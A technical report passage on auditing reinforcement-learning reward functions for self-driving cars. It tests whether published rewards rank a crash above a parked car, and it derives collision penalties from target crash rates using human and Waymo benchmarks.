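The correction is to the return for LeTS-Drive's crash, which the survey's appendix gives as −516. That is the formula's result for a collision at zero speed. At the 1.35 m/s that Knox and colleagues assume, the return is −2,342, which agrees with their later calculations for this reward. The parked car ranks above the crash with either figure.

All nine rewards give the safe arrival the highest return, so a designer who checked only the best outcome would have found nothing wrong. Knox and colleagues didn't calculate returns for the other nine papers in their survey, but they expect a similar proportion to fail, based on reading the formulas.

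The figures depend on the assumption that returns are not discounted and that the route is 1 km long where a paper doesn't give enough information to estimate its length. They also depend on the assumption that the car drives as well as possible until it crashes, which raises the crash return and makes a reward more likely to fail. In most of the seven failures, even slow driving earns points at every step, so worse driving before the crash would not change the order.

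With a target speed in the reward, the order depends on the rule for ending a drive, so an auditor who had only the formula would get the order wrong. The reward gives a stationary car 0.25 points per step, because standing still is only partly wrong when the target is 30 km/h. Knox and colleagues assume that a rule against standing still ends the drive after ten seconds, which leaves the parked car with 25 points. Without that rule, by the author's calculation, the parked car would outscore the crash after four minutes and the safe arrival after eight.

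All seven rewards that failed contain hints about how to drive, and the two that passed contain none. This fits the warnings about reward shaping, but removing the hints is not enough to prevent misranking. Jaeger and colleagues describe early lane-keeping work that rewarded only forward speed and ended the drive at an infraction. That reward contains hardly any hint, but a car that crashed after a minute would still keep the points it earned before the crash. The two rewards that passed give no points for progress along the way. One only subtracts points, and the other gives a single point on arrival.

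### Newer rewards

The author applied the same test to five rewards published in 2025 and 2026, again assuming clean driving until the crash and, where speed matters, a speed of 10 m/s.

| Reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL, in CARLA | 49 | 0 | Crash |
| *SceneFactory*, 100 m route | about 94 | below 0 | Crash |
| Tartu self-play, strictest collision weight | 0.25 per waypoint, minus 2 | 0 | Crash, after more than 8 waypoints |
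| *Beyond Policy Support* | −5 for the last 3.2 seconds | 0 | Parked over 3.2 seconds, possibly the crash over a whole drive |
| *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, nine terms, 1 km route | about −3.9 | about 0 | Parked |

CaRL fails because its collision penalty is only one point. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately kept it that small because a larger penalty would punish the policy for setting off at all early in training, when it still crashes on most drives. Ranking this crash below parking would take a penalty of more than 50 points. With that penalty, a policy early in training that crashed after 5% of the route would score below −45, and it could most easily improve its score by not moving.

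The finished CaRL policy nevertheless had a benchmark collision rate with other vehicles of 0.36, compared with 2.42 for its predecessor, Roach. Failing the test therefore proves that a reward misranks policies, but a policy trained on that reward will not necessarily drive badly.

*SceneFactory* (2026), a simulator that trains many vehicles at once, gives 45 points for reaching the goal and subtracts 6 for a collision. It also rewards progress with a weight of 2 and subtracts 0.05 points when a car is moving below 1 m/s, which is meant to stop the policy from learning to wait. If the progress weight applies to each metre, as the cap of 2 m per step suggests, three metres of progress offset the collision penalty. This calculation counts only progress, collisions and idling.

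In the Tartu reward, the size of the collision penalty relative to the reward for progress depends on how closely the waypoints are spaced. Sisask and colleagues give 0.25 points for each waypoint and subtract C(1 + 0.1v) for hitting another vehicle, where v is the speed in m/s and C is a random weight between 0 and 1. At 10 m/s with C = 1, a collision loses 2 points, which is the reward for eight waypoints. Doubling the number of waypoints on the same road would double the reward for progress without changing the penalty. An auditor therefore needs to know the waypoint spacing as well as the formula.

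*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) comes closer to solving the problem. It scores driving in chunks of 32 steps, or 3.2 seconds, and a collision anywhere in a chunk replaces all of that chunk's reward with −5. The car therefore loses the points it earned just before the crash, but it keeps those from earlier chunks. If a step at the speed limit earns one point, a collision-free chunk is worth about 27, so a car that crashes in the second chunk would still score well above a parked one.

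Only *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* passes without such complications. Its reward for moving along the lane is so small that the crash would score higher than parking only on routes of roughly 30 km or more. Its simpler three-term version gives −1.5 for the crash, 0 for parking and 1 for arriving. But the weights it uses to create aggressive traffic also pass, with about −1.1 for the crash. Since a reward designed to produce bad driving can pass, the test is useful mainly for ruling rewards out.

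### Why compare with a parked car at all

The test ranks staying parked below arriving and above crashing, so it doesn't treat parking as good driving. Nobody would buy a car that never leaves its space, but staying parked is a real option. People sometimes refuse to drive in severe weather, and a fleet operator can do the same.

The upper half of the order needs checking too. Jaeger and colleagues discuss an earlier reward that penalised only collisions and leaving the road. It correctly ranks parking above crashing, but gives a parked car and a safe arrival the same return of zero. The policy trained on it learned to drive because it also imitated human drivers, and because the recorded traffic in its simulator ran into any car that stood still.

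A more practical objection is that a reward strict enough to pass may be impossible to learn from. A beginner crashes often, so if the penalty for crashing is large, standing still scores better than driving, and the policy may never learn to do anything else. Knox and colleagues take this seriously but don't think it justifies a lenient reward. A collision weight low enough to get a beginner moving is too low for a competent driver, and a task's real objective shouldn't depend on how good the policy is. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small collision weight and raising it to its true value during training. An auditor can accept such a schedule if it is recorded, and should run the test on the final weight.

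### Scoring many pairs at once

Three drives test only a small part of a reward function. A longer list might pair a slow arrival with a fast one that ran a red light, or a car that goes at a green light with one that sits through it. Jaeger and colleagues found that policies trained on the Roach reward did wait at green lights early in training, apparently because standing at the next red light earned the full speed reward with no risk of a collision.

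Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a single number for such a list, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks pairs of trajectories, the reward function ranks the same pairs by return, and the coefficient measures how far the two rankings agree:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

The formula is Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between rankings. P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

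The driving example has four items. A safe drive returns 10 points, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. The fourth item, the gamble, is a policy that arrives safely nine times in ten and otherwise crashes, so its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward therefore ranks them in the order safe drive, gamble, parked car, crash. A person would probably rank the parked car above the gamble. The two orders would then agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, giving σ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. This reward correctly ranks a parked car above a crash, but it also ranks a car that crashes on one trip in ten above a car that stays parked.

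For the three CARLA drives, the coefficient is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Without any progress term, the reward orders two pairs correctly and ties the third, so its coefficient, adjusted for the tie, is 2/√(3 × 2), or 0.82. The author calculated both figures.

The coefficient stays the same when a change to the reward doesn't affect the ranking. For example, multiplying every reward by 10 doesn't change it. Neither does potential-based shaping, provided that the two drives in each pair begin from the same situation or the same mix of situations. In a driving audit, this means starting both cars from the same parking space, with the same route and traffic. People also don't have to rank every pair, so they can leave out pairs on which they reasonably disagree.

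Other measures need different inputs. Muslimani and colleagues compare theirs with four:

- Gleave and colleagues (2021) and Wulfe and colleagues (2022) measure the distance between two reward functions, which requires a correct one to start from. Nobody has that for driving, though such a distance could show how far a revised reward has moved from an approved version.
- Brown and colleagues (2021) verify alignment in terms of the best policies, so their method can miss errors further down the order.
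- Knox and MacGlashan (2024) use human preferences, as the coefficient does, but their method only detects whether a misalignment exists. It doesn't measure how large it is.

Two small experiments suggest that the coefficient helps designers. In the first, Muslimani and colleagues gave 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning pairs of reward functions for a toy task, in which an agent on a 4 × 4 grid looks for food and water, and asked them to choose the reward that better matched an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. With only the formulas and the ranked video clips, participants chose the reward that trained better policies 65% of the time, and more than half of them did no better than chance. They chose it 93% of the time when they also had the coefficient, and 95% when they had a plot of the two rankings as well.

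That study used the task's own performance measure as the expert, so the coefficient was calculated from something close to the answer. The result is better evidence that people misjudge formulas by reading them than that the coefficient finds good rewards. The study also supports using a short list of trajectories, since scores from 12 closely tracked scores from 1,200. But the test took place on a grid with four corners, where no outcome is both rare and disastrous.

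The second experiment used human judgment and a harder task. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, had 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land on a pad between two flags. One of the researchers had watched 148 pairs of clips and picked the better landing in each. All participants could see the returns their weights gave both clips in every pair, and six also saw the coefficient. Policies trained on those six participants' final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five. With groups this small, the true difference could be much smaller or larger. Training on the simulator's standard reward produced landings in 100% of attempts. Even with the coefficient, participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average.

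Someone who adjusts weights 44 times to raise a score is fitting the weights to the pairs used to compute the score. An auditor should therefore keep a separate set of pairs that the designers haven't seen.

The coefficient can also save training runs. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write reward functions for a racing game and used a version of the coefficient to discard the worst before training. Training their baseline racing agent takes about ten days on one GPU and a dozen PlayStation consoles. Their version compares the average reward per step instead of the total because the clips differ in length. In a crash test, that would be a mistake because averaging can hide the difference between a crash and a safe arrival. By the author's calculation, at a steady 60 km/h the CARLA reward gives 501 points over 300 steps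 for the crash and 1,003 over 600 for the safe arrival, so both average 1.67 points per step.

### A separate rule for crash pairs

The coefficient gives every pair the same weight. If a reward function gets 99 pairs right and one wrong, with no ties, it scores (99 − 1)/100 = 0.98. The score is the same whether the wrong pair is two nearly identical lane changes or a crash ranked above a parked car.

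The score also depends on which pairs are compared. The CARLA reward scores 0.33 on its three drives. Adding 97 pairs that it ranks correctly, such as 600 m of clean driving against 500 m, raises the score to 0.98, even though the reward is unchanged. A reward that ranked every crash correctly but reversed ten pairs with mild differences in comfort would score only 0.80 on a list of 100 pairs.

Crash pairs therefore need a pass-or-fail rule of their own. The author suggests the following:

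- List in advance every pair in which one drive ends in a collision and people agree that the other drive is better.
- Fail the reward if it reverses or ties any of them, whatever the coefficient on the full list.
- Calculate the coefficient on the remaining pairs, and publish every reversed pair beside it.

The crash list should vary the impact speed, the object hit and the point on the route. The point on the route matters because, in CaRL, a crash in the first 1% of the route ranks below parking, while every later crash after clean driving ranks above parking. The safer alternatives should also vary, and could include staying parked, stopping at the roadside and arriving late.

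Publishing the reversed pairs shows designers what to fix. In the 2025 experiment, 73% of participants liked the version with the plot best, and one explained that it showed exactly which trajectories were out of line. Some participants found the number alone too condensed to use.

### Where the human ranking comes from

A ranking can come from one person, a panel, or rules that a public body has already agreed on. Knox and colleagues count regulations as a source of preferences because regulations settle questions among many stakeholders. Using existing rules takes the least work in an audit, since nobody has to vote on whether stopping at a red light is better than running it.

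The experiments above suggest several ways to obtain judgments on questions that the law leaves open, though none is ideal for road driving. A single researcher made all 148 Lunar Lander judgments. For two simulated robot tasks, the 2026 study used ratings from six or seven people, converted each person's ratings into thousands of pairs, and trained a separate reward model for each person. In Gran Turismo, the researchers labelled 1,429 pairs of solo laps by lap time alone, and 118 pairs of races by signs of aggression such as collisions and leaving the track. Ma and colleagues used a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to choose the better driver in each pair.

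Labels from lap times or a model can't establish what people agree on, though they are easy to produce. A lap-time label comes from a formula, so testing a reward against it only compares two formulas. A model's choices need to be checked against human choices before they can replace them.

None of these experiments measured how often people agree about ordinary road driving, so an audit has to measure it. Muslimani and colleagues expect raters to agree when two trajectories are starkly different and to struggle when they are similar, which is a good reason to start with very different pairs. Several people should judge each pair independently, and the panel should include pedestrians, cyclists and residents as well as passengers, because a brisk drive that passengers enjoy can frighten people outside the car.

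A small panel's unanimity does not show that nearly everyone agrees. If ten randomly chosen people all prefer the same drive, the author calculates with 95% confidence only that at least 74% of the population would agree. Showing at least 95% agreement with the same confidence takes 59 unanimous raters. A panel of ten is enough to reveal a disputed pair, but failing a reward over a crash pair should also be justified by law or by an explicit decision of the approving body.

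### Testing learned reward models

Some developers learn the reward from human choices instead of writing it by hand. They usually fit a model so that the preferred trajectory in each pair receives the higher return. Knox and colleagues point out that there is no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the right one, but that their checks can evaluate it in part. The crash-versus-parked test suits learned rewards well because it needs only two returns.

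If the reward is a neural network, the auditor has no formula to work through, so they have to simulate both drives, feed every step to the network and add up its outputs. They also need to test more than one crash, because a network can rank one collision correctly and a similar one wrongly.

High agreement with the training data is weak evidence of safety if the labels favour the wrong behaviour. Muslimani and colleagues trained reward models for Gran Turismo on pairs of races in which the more aggressive race was labelled as better. The models learned collision penalties close to zero, compared with 0.5 in the game's default reward. With pairs labelled to favour timid driving, their preferred method learned a penalty of 2.4. The learning worked as intended both times. A coefficient calculated from the aggressive pairs would not have revealed that the models barely penalised collisions,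 but checking them against a separate list of crash pairs could have.

The training method can also drop rare cases. The researchers' preferred method, Soft-TAC, maximises a smooth version of the coefficient:

E[y · tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))]

G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories, y is 1 if the person chose the first and −1 if they chose the second, and α sets how quickly the curve flattens. When the model is badly wrong about a pair, the curve is nearly flat and the pair has almost no influence on the next update. For example, if α(G₁ − G₂) is 3 but the person chose the second trajectory, the slope is about 1% of its value at a tie. This protects the model from mistaken labels, and in Gran Turismo it produced faster laps than the standard method. But a few correctly labelled crash pairs that conflict with thousands of others look the same as mistaken labels, so they may also have almost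 no influence.

Human comparisons of equal-length clips also can't determine a constant added to the reward at every step, because it changes both returns by the same amount. Whole drives differ in length, so the constant can change their order. In the CARLA example, the crash comes after 300 steps at 60 km/h, while the parked car stays until the time limit at 3,600 steps. Adding 0.2 points per step raises the return from 501 to 561 for the crash and from 0 to 720 for the parked car, which reverses their order. Two learned rewards could therefore give the same order for every pair of clips that people judged but opposite orders for crashing and staying parked. An auditor has to run the test on complete drives, with the time limit and ending rules used in training.

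## Calculating how many crashes the reward will accept

A reward can rank parking above a certain crash and still rank it below a drive with a one-in-seven chance of crashing. To measure this tolerance, Knox and colleagues compare the parked car with a gamble, in which the car arrives safely with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway. At one value of p, setting off and staying parked have the same expected return:

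G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

This is the reward's indifference point. Solving for p gives:

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

If the car arrives safely more often than this, the reward ranks driving above parking.

Trips vary in length, so Knox and colleagues convert p into kilometres per crash. At the indifference point, the car makes p/(1 − p) safe trips for every crash, and the trip that ends in the crash adds another half route:

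km per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

A higher figure means a stricter reward. The seven published rewards that rank a crash above parking have no indifference point, because driving scores higher even if every trip ends in a crash.

### Two worked cases

Knox and colleagues calculated the indifference point for the two rewards that rank parking above the crash. One comes from *LeTS-Drive* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2019), in which a simulated car drives through crowds of pedestrians on maps 40 m across. Besides a collision penalty that grows with speed, the car loses 0.1 points every 0.1 seconds and another 0.1 whenever it speeds up or slows down. Dividing 40 m by the average drive time of 29.6 seconds gives the assumed speed at the crash, 1.35 m/s.

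The other reward comes from *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Isele, Rahimi and colleagues, 2017). It gives 1 point for crossing a junction, subtracts 10 for a collision and subtracts 0.01 for every 0.2-second step. Knox and colleagues assume a crossing of about 20 m that takes 4 seconds, with a time limit of 20 seconds.

| | LeTS-Drive | Junction reward |
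|---|---|---|
| Safe arrival | −31.42 | 0.8 |
| Parked | −120 | −1 |
| Crash halfway | −2,342 | −10.1 |
| p at the indifference point | 0.9617 | 0.835 |
| Safe trips per crash | 25 | 5 |
| **Km per crash** | **1.02** | **0.11** |

The LeTS-Drive column uses the corrected crash return. The −515.71 in the survey's journal version would give p = 0.817 and 0.20 km per crash.

Both results depend heavily on the time limit, because the parked car loses points until time runs out. By the author's calculation, halving the LeTS-Drive limit to 60 seconds would raise the figure from 1.02 to 3.2 km per crash. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds at junctions where objects block the view, and using that limit would lower their figure from 0.11 to about 0.05 km. A cancelled trip does inconvenience the passenger, but the penalty for it shouldn't depend on the simulator's time limit. An auditor should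 agree on that penalty before doing the calculation.

In the junction experiments, this tolerant reward ranks a policy that sometimes crashes above one that never does. Where an obstruction 30 m long blocked the view, a learned policy that could creep forward got across in 92.8% of runs and crashed in 7.1%. A rule-based policy that also crept forward never crashed, but it got across in 84.1% of runs, ran out of time in the rest, and took more than twice as long on average. The author calculates undiscounted expected returns of about −0.37 for the learned policy and −0.84 for the rule-based one. The other cars could not brake, which makes crashes more likely than in real traffic, but the penalty of 10 points is still too small to put the crash-free policy first.

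### Applying the test to newer rewards

On a 1 km route at 10 m/s, the nine-term reward in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* gives about 1.25 points for a safe arrival and −3.9 for a crash halfway. By the author's calculation, its indifference point is 3.6 km per crash.

The Tartu reward allows more crashes. Sisask and colleagues place waypoints about five seconds apart at the speed limit, which at 50 km/h means about 14 per kilometre. These are worth 3.6 points, and the small terms for speed and lane position bring the total to about 4 points per kilometre. A collision at 50 km/h loses 2.4 points when the collision weight is at its maximum, as it was in their tests. The reward therefore ranks driving above parking if the car averages more than about 0.6 km between crashes.

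These figures don't predict how often a trained policy will crash. Cai and colleagues recorded collisions in 0.2% of about 1,000 drives, or roughly one every 20 km, although their reward would have accepted one every kilometre. Gigaflow also drove 3 million km between incidents with reward terms much like Tartu's. Avoiding a crash always raises the return if it doesn't reduce the reward in other ways, so even a small penalty can teach a policy to avoid most crashes. The crash rate the reward accepts matters when driving safely means taking longer or making less progress, as it does in fog or at a junction with a blocked view.

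### Comparison with human drivers

Knox and colleagues compared their results with estimated crash rates for American drivers. They used the age groups with the fewest and the most collisions per kilometre, 50 to 60 and 16 to 17, and added a drunk driver of 16 or 17, whose risk they assumed to be 37 times that of a sober one. None of the nine rewards requires safer driving than the drunk teenager's. The strictest, LeTS-Drive, would approve a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as that teenager.

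Working backwards from that factor, Knox and colleagues get roughly 2,000 km per collision for the drunk teenager and 75,000 km for the sober one. Because the law allows only the sober teenager to drive, they treat the two figures as very rough bounds on the risk that American society accepts.

The comparison is imperfect because the human figures count collisions reported to the police on all kinds of roads, while the LeTS-Drive figure counts any contact at walking pace on a 40 m drive through a crowd. A careful human would also hit more people per kilometre in such a crowd than on an ordinary road. But these differences are unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000, especially when the human baseline is a driver nobody would allow on the road.

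### Working out the penalty from a target

The same calculation can run in the other direction, from an agreed crash rate to the collision penalty. The following rule is the author's own derivation. Suppose that parking scores zero, driving earns r points per kilometre, and the approving body wants at least D kilometres per crash. Over D kilometres with one crash, the car earns rD and loses the penalty C. Driving and parking are equal when

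C = rD

The crash penalty must at least equal the points earned over the target distance between crashes, or the reward will accept more crashes than the target allows. The original CARLA reward gives about 1,000 points per kilometre, so a target of 500,000 km per crash requires a penalty of 500 million points. The reward's actual penalty is at most 0.00002 on the damage scale assumed earlier.

If parking doesn't score zero, or much of the reward comes on arrival, the rule needs the returns of whole drives:

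C = n × (G(success) − G(parked)) + (B − G(parked))

Here n is the number of safe trips per crash, which equals D divided by the route length, minus 0.5. B is the return of the crash drive before the collision penalty. The table applies the two rules to five rewards, with a target of 500,000 km per crash.

| Reward | Penalty now | Km per crash accepted now | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL, 1 km route | 1 | 0.01 | 50 million |
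| Junction reward | 10 | 0.11 | 45 million |
| Tartu self-play, 50 km/h | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2 million |
| LeTS-Drive, 1.35 m/s | 2,326 | 1.02 | 1.1 billion |
| Nine-term self-play, 1 km route, 10 m/s | 4 | 3.6 | 620,000 |

The penalties in the last column differ so much mainly because the rewards use different units. The ratio of each penalty to the points for driving is the meaningful comparison.

This rule only determines whether driving ranks above parking. Choosing between two policies that both drive requires a different calculation, the break-even collision penalty, which uses both policies' crash rates.

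### Choosing the target

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes its crash rates alongside a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. The figures run to June 2026 and cover 271 million driverless miles. The author converted them from crashes per million miles.

| Type of crash | Human benchmark | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | one per 427,000 km | one per 2.4 million km |
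| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | one per 1.0 million km | one per 5.5 million km |
| Serious injury or death | one per 7.7 million km | about one per 150 million km |

A target of 500,000 km per crash is therefore slightly stricter than the human benchmark for injury crashes. Matching the robotaxi rate would take a penalty almost five times as large, or 2.4 billion points at 1,000 points per kilometre. The lowest row is less certain because the reduction Waymo reports suggests it has had only about three such crashes.

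The right human benchmark also depends on where the vehicle will drive. It is one injury crash per 240,000 km in San Francisco and one per 825,000 km in Phoenix. Applying an average to both cities would make the standard too lenient in Phoenix and stricter than human performance in San Francisco.

Waymo calculated these figures itself and left out motorways. The injury benchmark is adjusted for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. The other two benchmarks are not, so human crash rates may be higher than those rows show. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars travel only on city streets mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The benchmarks are a reasonable starting point for a robotaxi on similar streets, but they don't apply to a lorry on a motorway.

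The target and the reward have to count the same events. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle changed speed by as much as 1 mph. A simulator that treats any contact as a collision would count all of these, so applying an injury-crash target to its count would be far too strict. Waymo's comparison also includes crashes regardless of who was at fault, and nearly half of its injury crashes were rear-end collisions. If a reward ignores collisions that happen while the car is standing still, the target needs to leave them out as well.

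#### Several kinds of crash

A single penalty can't reflect both a dented bumper and a death. If crash type i has penalty Cᵢ and a target of Dᵢ kilometres, the reward is indifferent between parking and driving at exactly the target rates when

C₁/D₁ + C₂/D₂ + … = r

The types must not overlap, so a crash with a serious injury shouldn't also count as an ordinary injury crash. The equation sets the total expected loss but not how to divide it among the types. Setting every penalty to rDᵢ would be a mistake, because with three types the expected loss at the target rates would be three times the reward for driving.

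One way to set the proportions is to price each outcome in money. Government agencies use a value of a statistical life, which puts a price on reducing a small risk of death across many people. The US Department of Transportation's figure was $11.6 million in 2020, according to Knox and colleagues. They suggest pricing the other outcomes by what people would pay.

Using money to set the overall level of risk is harder to defend. Suppose, for example, that a kilometre of travel is worth $1 more than staying at home, after all costs except crashes. If all crashes were fatal, a price of $11.6 million per death would make the reward accept one death every 11.6 million km. If travel were worth $2 more per kilometre, it would accept one every 5.8 million km. More valuable trips would justify more deaths, including deaths of people outside the car who gain nothing from the trip. An approving body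 that wants the same level of safety on every trip should first set the kilometres per crash, then use prices only to weigh one kind of harm against another.

Regulators' existing figures are of limited help. California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires test companies to report every collision and how far their vehicles drive per disengagement, which is when the automated system switches off or a safety driver takes over, but neither requirement sets an acceptable number of crashes. Knox and colleagues note that the disengagement figure also ignores how difficult the driving was and how bad the avoided outcome would have been. Frequent takeovers by a cautious safety driver can prevent collisions while making the figure worse.

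### Large penalties and cars that never move

A large crash penalty can train a new policy to stay parked, because new policies still crash often. With a penalty of 500 million points, driving would score higher than staying parked only once the policy could cover 500,000 km per crash, and a policy that never moves can't learn to do that.

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) warns that collision penalties can make a policy's value function, its estimate of future reward, too pessimistic, although the published evidence comes from much smaller penalties. The paper suggests ensuring that the policy also receives enough positive rewards early on, which developers can encourage by having it try more varied actions.

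Some cars stand still for reasons other than a large collision penalty. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) added a reward for speed because a penalty for collisions alone made the car too conservative. Without a reward for progress, standing still is an ideal policy however small the penalty. Sisask and colleagues found that their cars became blocked in 17% of test scenarios, even though their collision penalty was tiny by the rule above. In some cases, the car had pulled out to pass another vehicle and met oncoming traffic, and both vehicles braked without making room. A developer who saw only the stationary car might reduce the collision penalty and fail to correct the actual fault.

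Rare, heavily penalised crashes also make learning noisy. In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) consider a manoeuvre that ends in an accident with probability p and otherwise has a return between −1 and 1. For the accident to matter in the average return, its penalty must be much larger than 1/p. The variance of the return grows with p times the square of the penalty, so it is also much larger than 1/p.

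For example, a car that drives 1 km at a time and crashes once every 500,000 km has a one-in-500,000 chance of losing 500 million points on each drive. The standard deviation of its return is about 707,000 points, while an ordinary drive earns 1,000. By the author's calculation, estimating its average return with a standard error of 100 points would take 50 million drives. This objection was stronger in 2016 than it is now. At Gigaflow's pace of 1.6 billion km in ten days, 50 million km takes about eight hours. That is practical for a final check, but not for each of the thousands of small updates in a training run.

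#### Starting from a better policy

*MindDrive* (2025) gives some support for starting with a policy that already drives well. It applied reinforcement learning to a driving model in simulation, with penalties for collisions, running red lights, leaving the route and ignoring stop signs. The success rate rose by 5.79 percentage points, so the penalties did not simply teach the car to stop.

But starting from a competent policy doesn't change the ranking. If that policy crashes once every 1,000 km and the penalty is set for one crash every 500,000 km, parking still has a much higher return. *MindDrive* also used a regularisation term, which discourages the policy from changing too much. Such a term may be what stops a competent policy from learning to stay parked, so an auditor should check whether training relied on one.

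#### Raising the penalty during training

The rule C = rD suggests a schedule for raising the penalty as the policy improves. At 1,000 points per kilometre, a policy that crashes every 10 km still scores higher by driving than by parking if the penalty is below 10,000. Once the policy drives 1,000 km per crash, the penalty can rise to just under 1 million. Parking never becomes the better choice because each increase follows an improvement.

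Knox and colleagues proposed raising the penalty in this way but did not test it. They leave it to future work to show that a policy can learn from a reward that passes their checks. The schedule also depends on measuring the crash rate, which takes more driving as crashes become rarer. If the policy stops improving at 10,000 km per crash, the penalty must still rise to its full value before approval. Parking will then rank above driving, which is the correct result for a vehicle that hasn't met the target.

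#### A separate limit on crashes

Some methods remove crashes from the reward and limit them instead. The policy maximises its return from progress and comfort while crashing no more than once per D kilometres. A parked car meets the limit but earns nothing, so any policy that drives usefully within the limit ranks above it.

To train under such a limit, developers often use a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty that rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls when it is comfortably inside. This chooses the penalty automatically, but it can be unstable. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a comparison of these methods for driving, notes that a method with a learned network of multipliers tends to oscillate. It proposes a fixed penalty, κ, on the amount by which the policy exceeds the limit:

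minimise f(x) + κ × Σ max(0, gᵢ(x))

Here f is the cost to minimise, and gᵢ is above zero only when the policy breaks limit i. If κ is at least as large as the biggest multiplier the original problem would need, the two problems have the same best solutions. Raising κ further therefore doesn't change the best solutions, whereas raising the penalty on every crash keeps making parking more attractive. The result covers only the best policies, so an auditor still has to check how the formula ranks policies that exceed the limit.

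The results are promising but come from simulators. In *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Harmonic Gradient for Safe and Efficient Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) calculate one direction of improvement for efficiency and another for safety, and combine them to minimize conflict. They report efficient driving on multi-lane roads with almost no violations of the safety limits. Almost no violations in a simulator can still mean far more than one crash in 500,000 km. In *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that limiting expected violations over the long term still leaves unsafe situations too likely, so they add a short-term limit.

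Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues go further and take safety out of the learning. Their learned policy chooses what the car should try to do, such as overtake or give way, and a separate planner turns that choice into a path that must satisfy fixed safety rules. The reward then needs no enormous collision penalty, and the learned part can't trade safety for progress. But strict rules can greatly reduce progress. On a busy six-lane crossing, Isele and colleagues tuned a rule-based driver until it had no collisions, and it got across within 20 seconds in only 39.2% of runs. Their best learned policy got across in time in 98.5% of runs but crashed in 0.84%.

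An approving body can debate a limit written as kilometres per crash more easily than a penalty of 500 million points. The limit also needs to be checked separately, because a planner's rules depend on assumptions about how hard other cars will brake and what the sensors can see. An auditor who tested only the reward of such a system would miss the part that determines how much risk it takes.

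## Searching for scenarios where the reward favours the dangerous choice

An auditor who picks the crash and the safe drive by hand can miss errors that appear only in particular traffic or at one point on the route. *Generative Planning for Temporally Coordinated Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a reward for the CARLA simulator that deducts 20 points for a collision or half of the points earned so far, whichever is smaller. A car that has earned 500 points therefore loses 20, while one that has earned 4 loses only 2. An auditor who tested only crashes halfway along a route would miss the smaller penalty.

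A computer can search for such cases. In the author's formulation, the problem is to find a scenario and two trajectories in it, τ₁ and τ₂, such that

D(τ₁) > D(τ₂) and G(τ₁) > G(τ₂)

where D is an agreed measure of danger, such as the speed of any collision, and G is the return. Both trajectories have to start from the same situation and be feasible. The car must be able to brake and steer as they require, and the other road users must react plausibly. Otherwise the search could condemn a reward by comparing a crash with an escape that no car could perform.

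For many rewards this problem is too easy. If a reward ranks crashing above staying parked, almost any scenario with a crash in it gives a misranked pair. A more informative search compares the best drive of each kind:

gap = highest return of any dangerous drive − highest return of any safe drive

If the best dangerous drive earns more than the best safe one, even a perfect learner would choose danger in that scenario. The CaRL reward fails the comparison with a parked car, but it can pass this one. Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks a 1 km route at the halfway point. Stopping 2 m behind it earns 49.8 points, and driving into it earns at most 49.

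### A junction where the order changes

*Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas for three rewards from V-Max, a framework that trains driving policies on recorded traffic. The "minimal" reward gives 0.2 points for every 0.1-second step in which the car makes progress along its route. It subtracts 1 point for a collision, leaving the road or running a red light, and 0.2 for each step off the route. A run lasts at most 80 steps, or 8 seconds.

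Imagine a car waiting to cross a busy road. It can pull out at once, in which case another car hits it after 2 seconds, or it can wait for a safe gap. The author assumes that a crash ends the run, that the car makes progress in every step once it moves, and that nobody discounts the rewards. The crash then earns 20 × 0.2 − 1 = 3 points. The return for waiting depends on the traffic:

| Time until a safe gap | Wait, then cross | Pull out and crash | Ranked higher |
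|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 10 | 3 | Waiting |
| 6 s | 4 | 3 | Waiting |
| 7 s | 2 | 3 | Crash |

The policy ranking changes when the wait reaches 6.5 seconds. An auditor who tested only a three-second wait would have passed the reward, but varying the wait time alone would have been enough to find the error.

The error comes partly from the short run, because a car that waits 7 seconds has only one second left to earn points. In a 20-second run it would earn 26 points. The car would also be credited with later reward if the learning algorithm treated the time limit as an interruption and estimated what would have followed.

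The "complete" V-Max reward adds 0.2 points for every comfortable step and penalties for speeding and a low time to collision. If standing still counts as comfortable, the seven-second wait earns 18 points and the crash at most 7. The comfort term then ranks the wait above the crash because it also rewards the car for surviving. Benchmark accuracy is nearly the same for policies trained on the two rewards, at 97.3% for the minimal one and 97.4% for the complete one.

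### Diagnosing a failure

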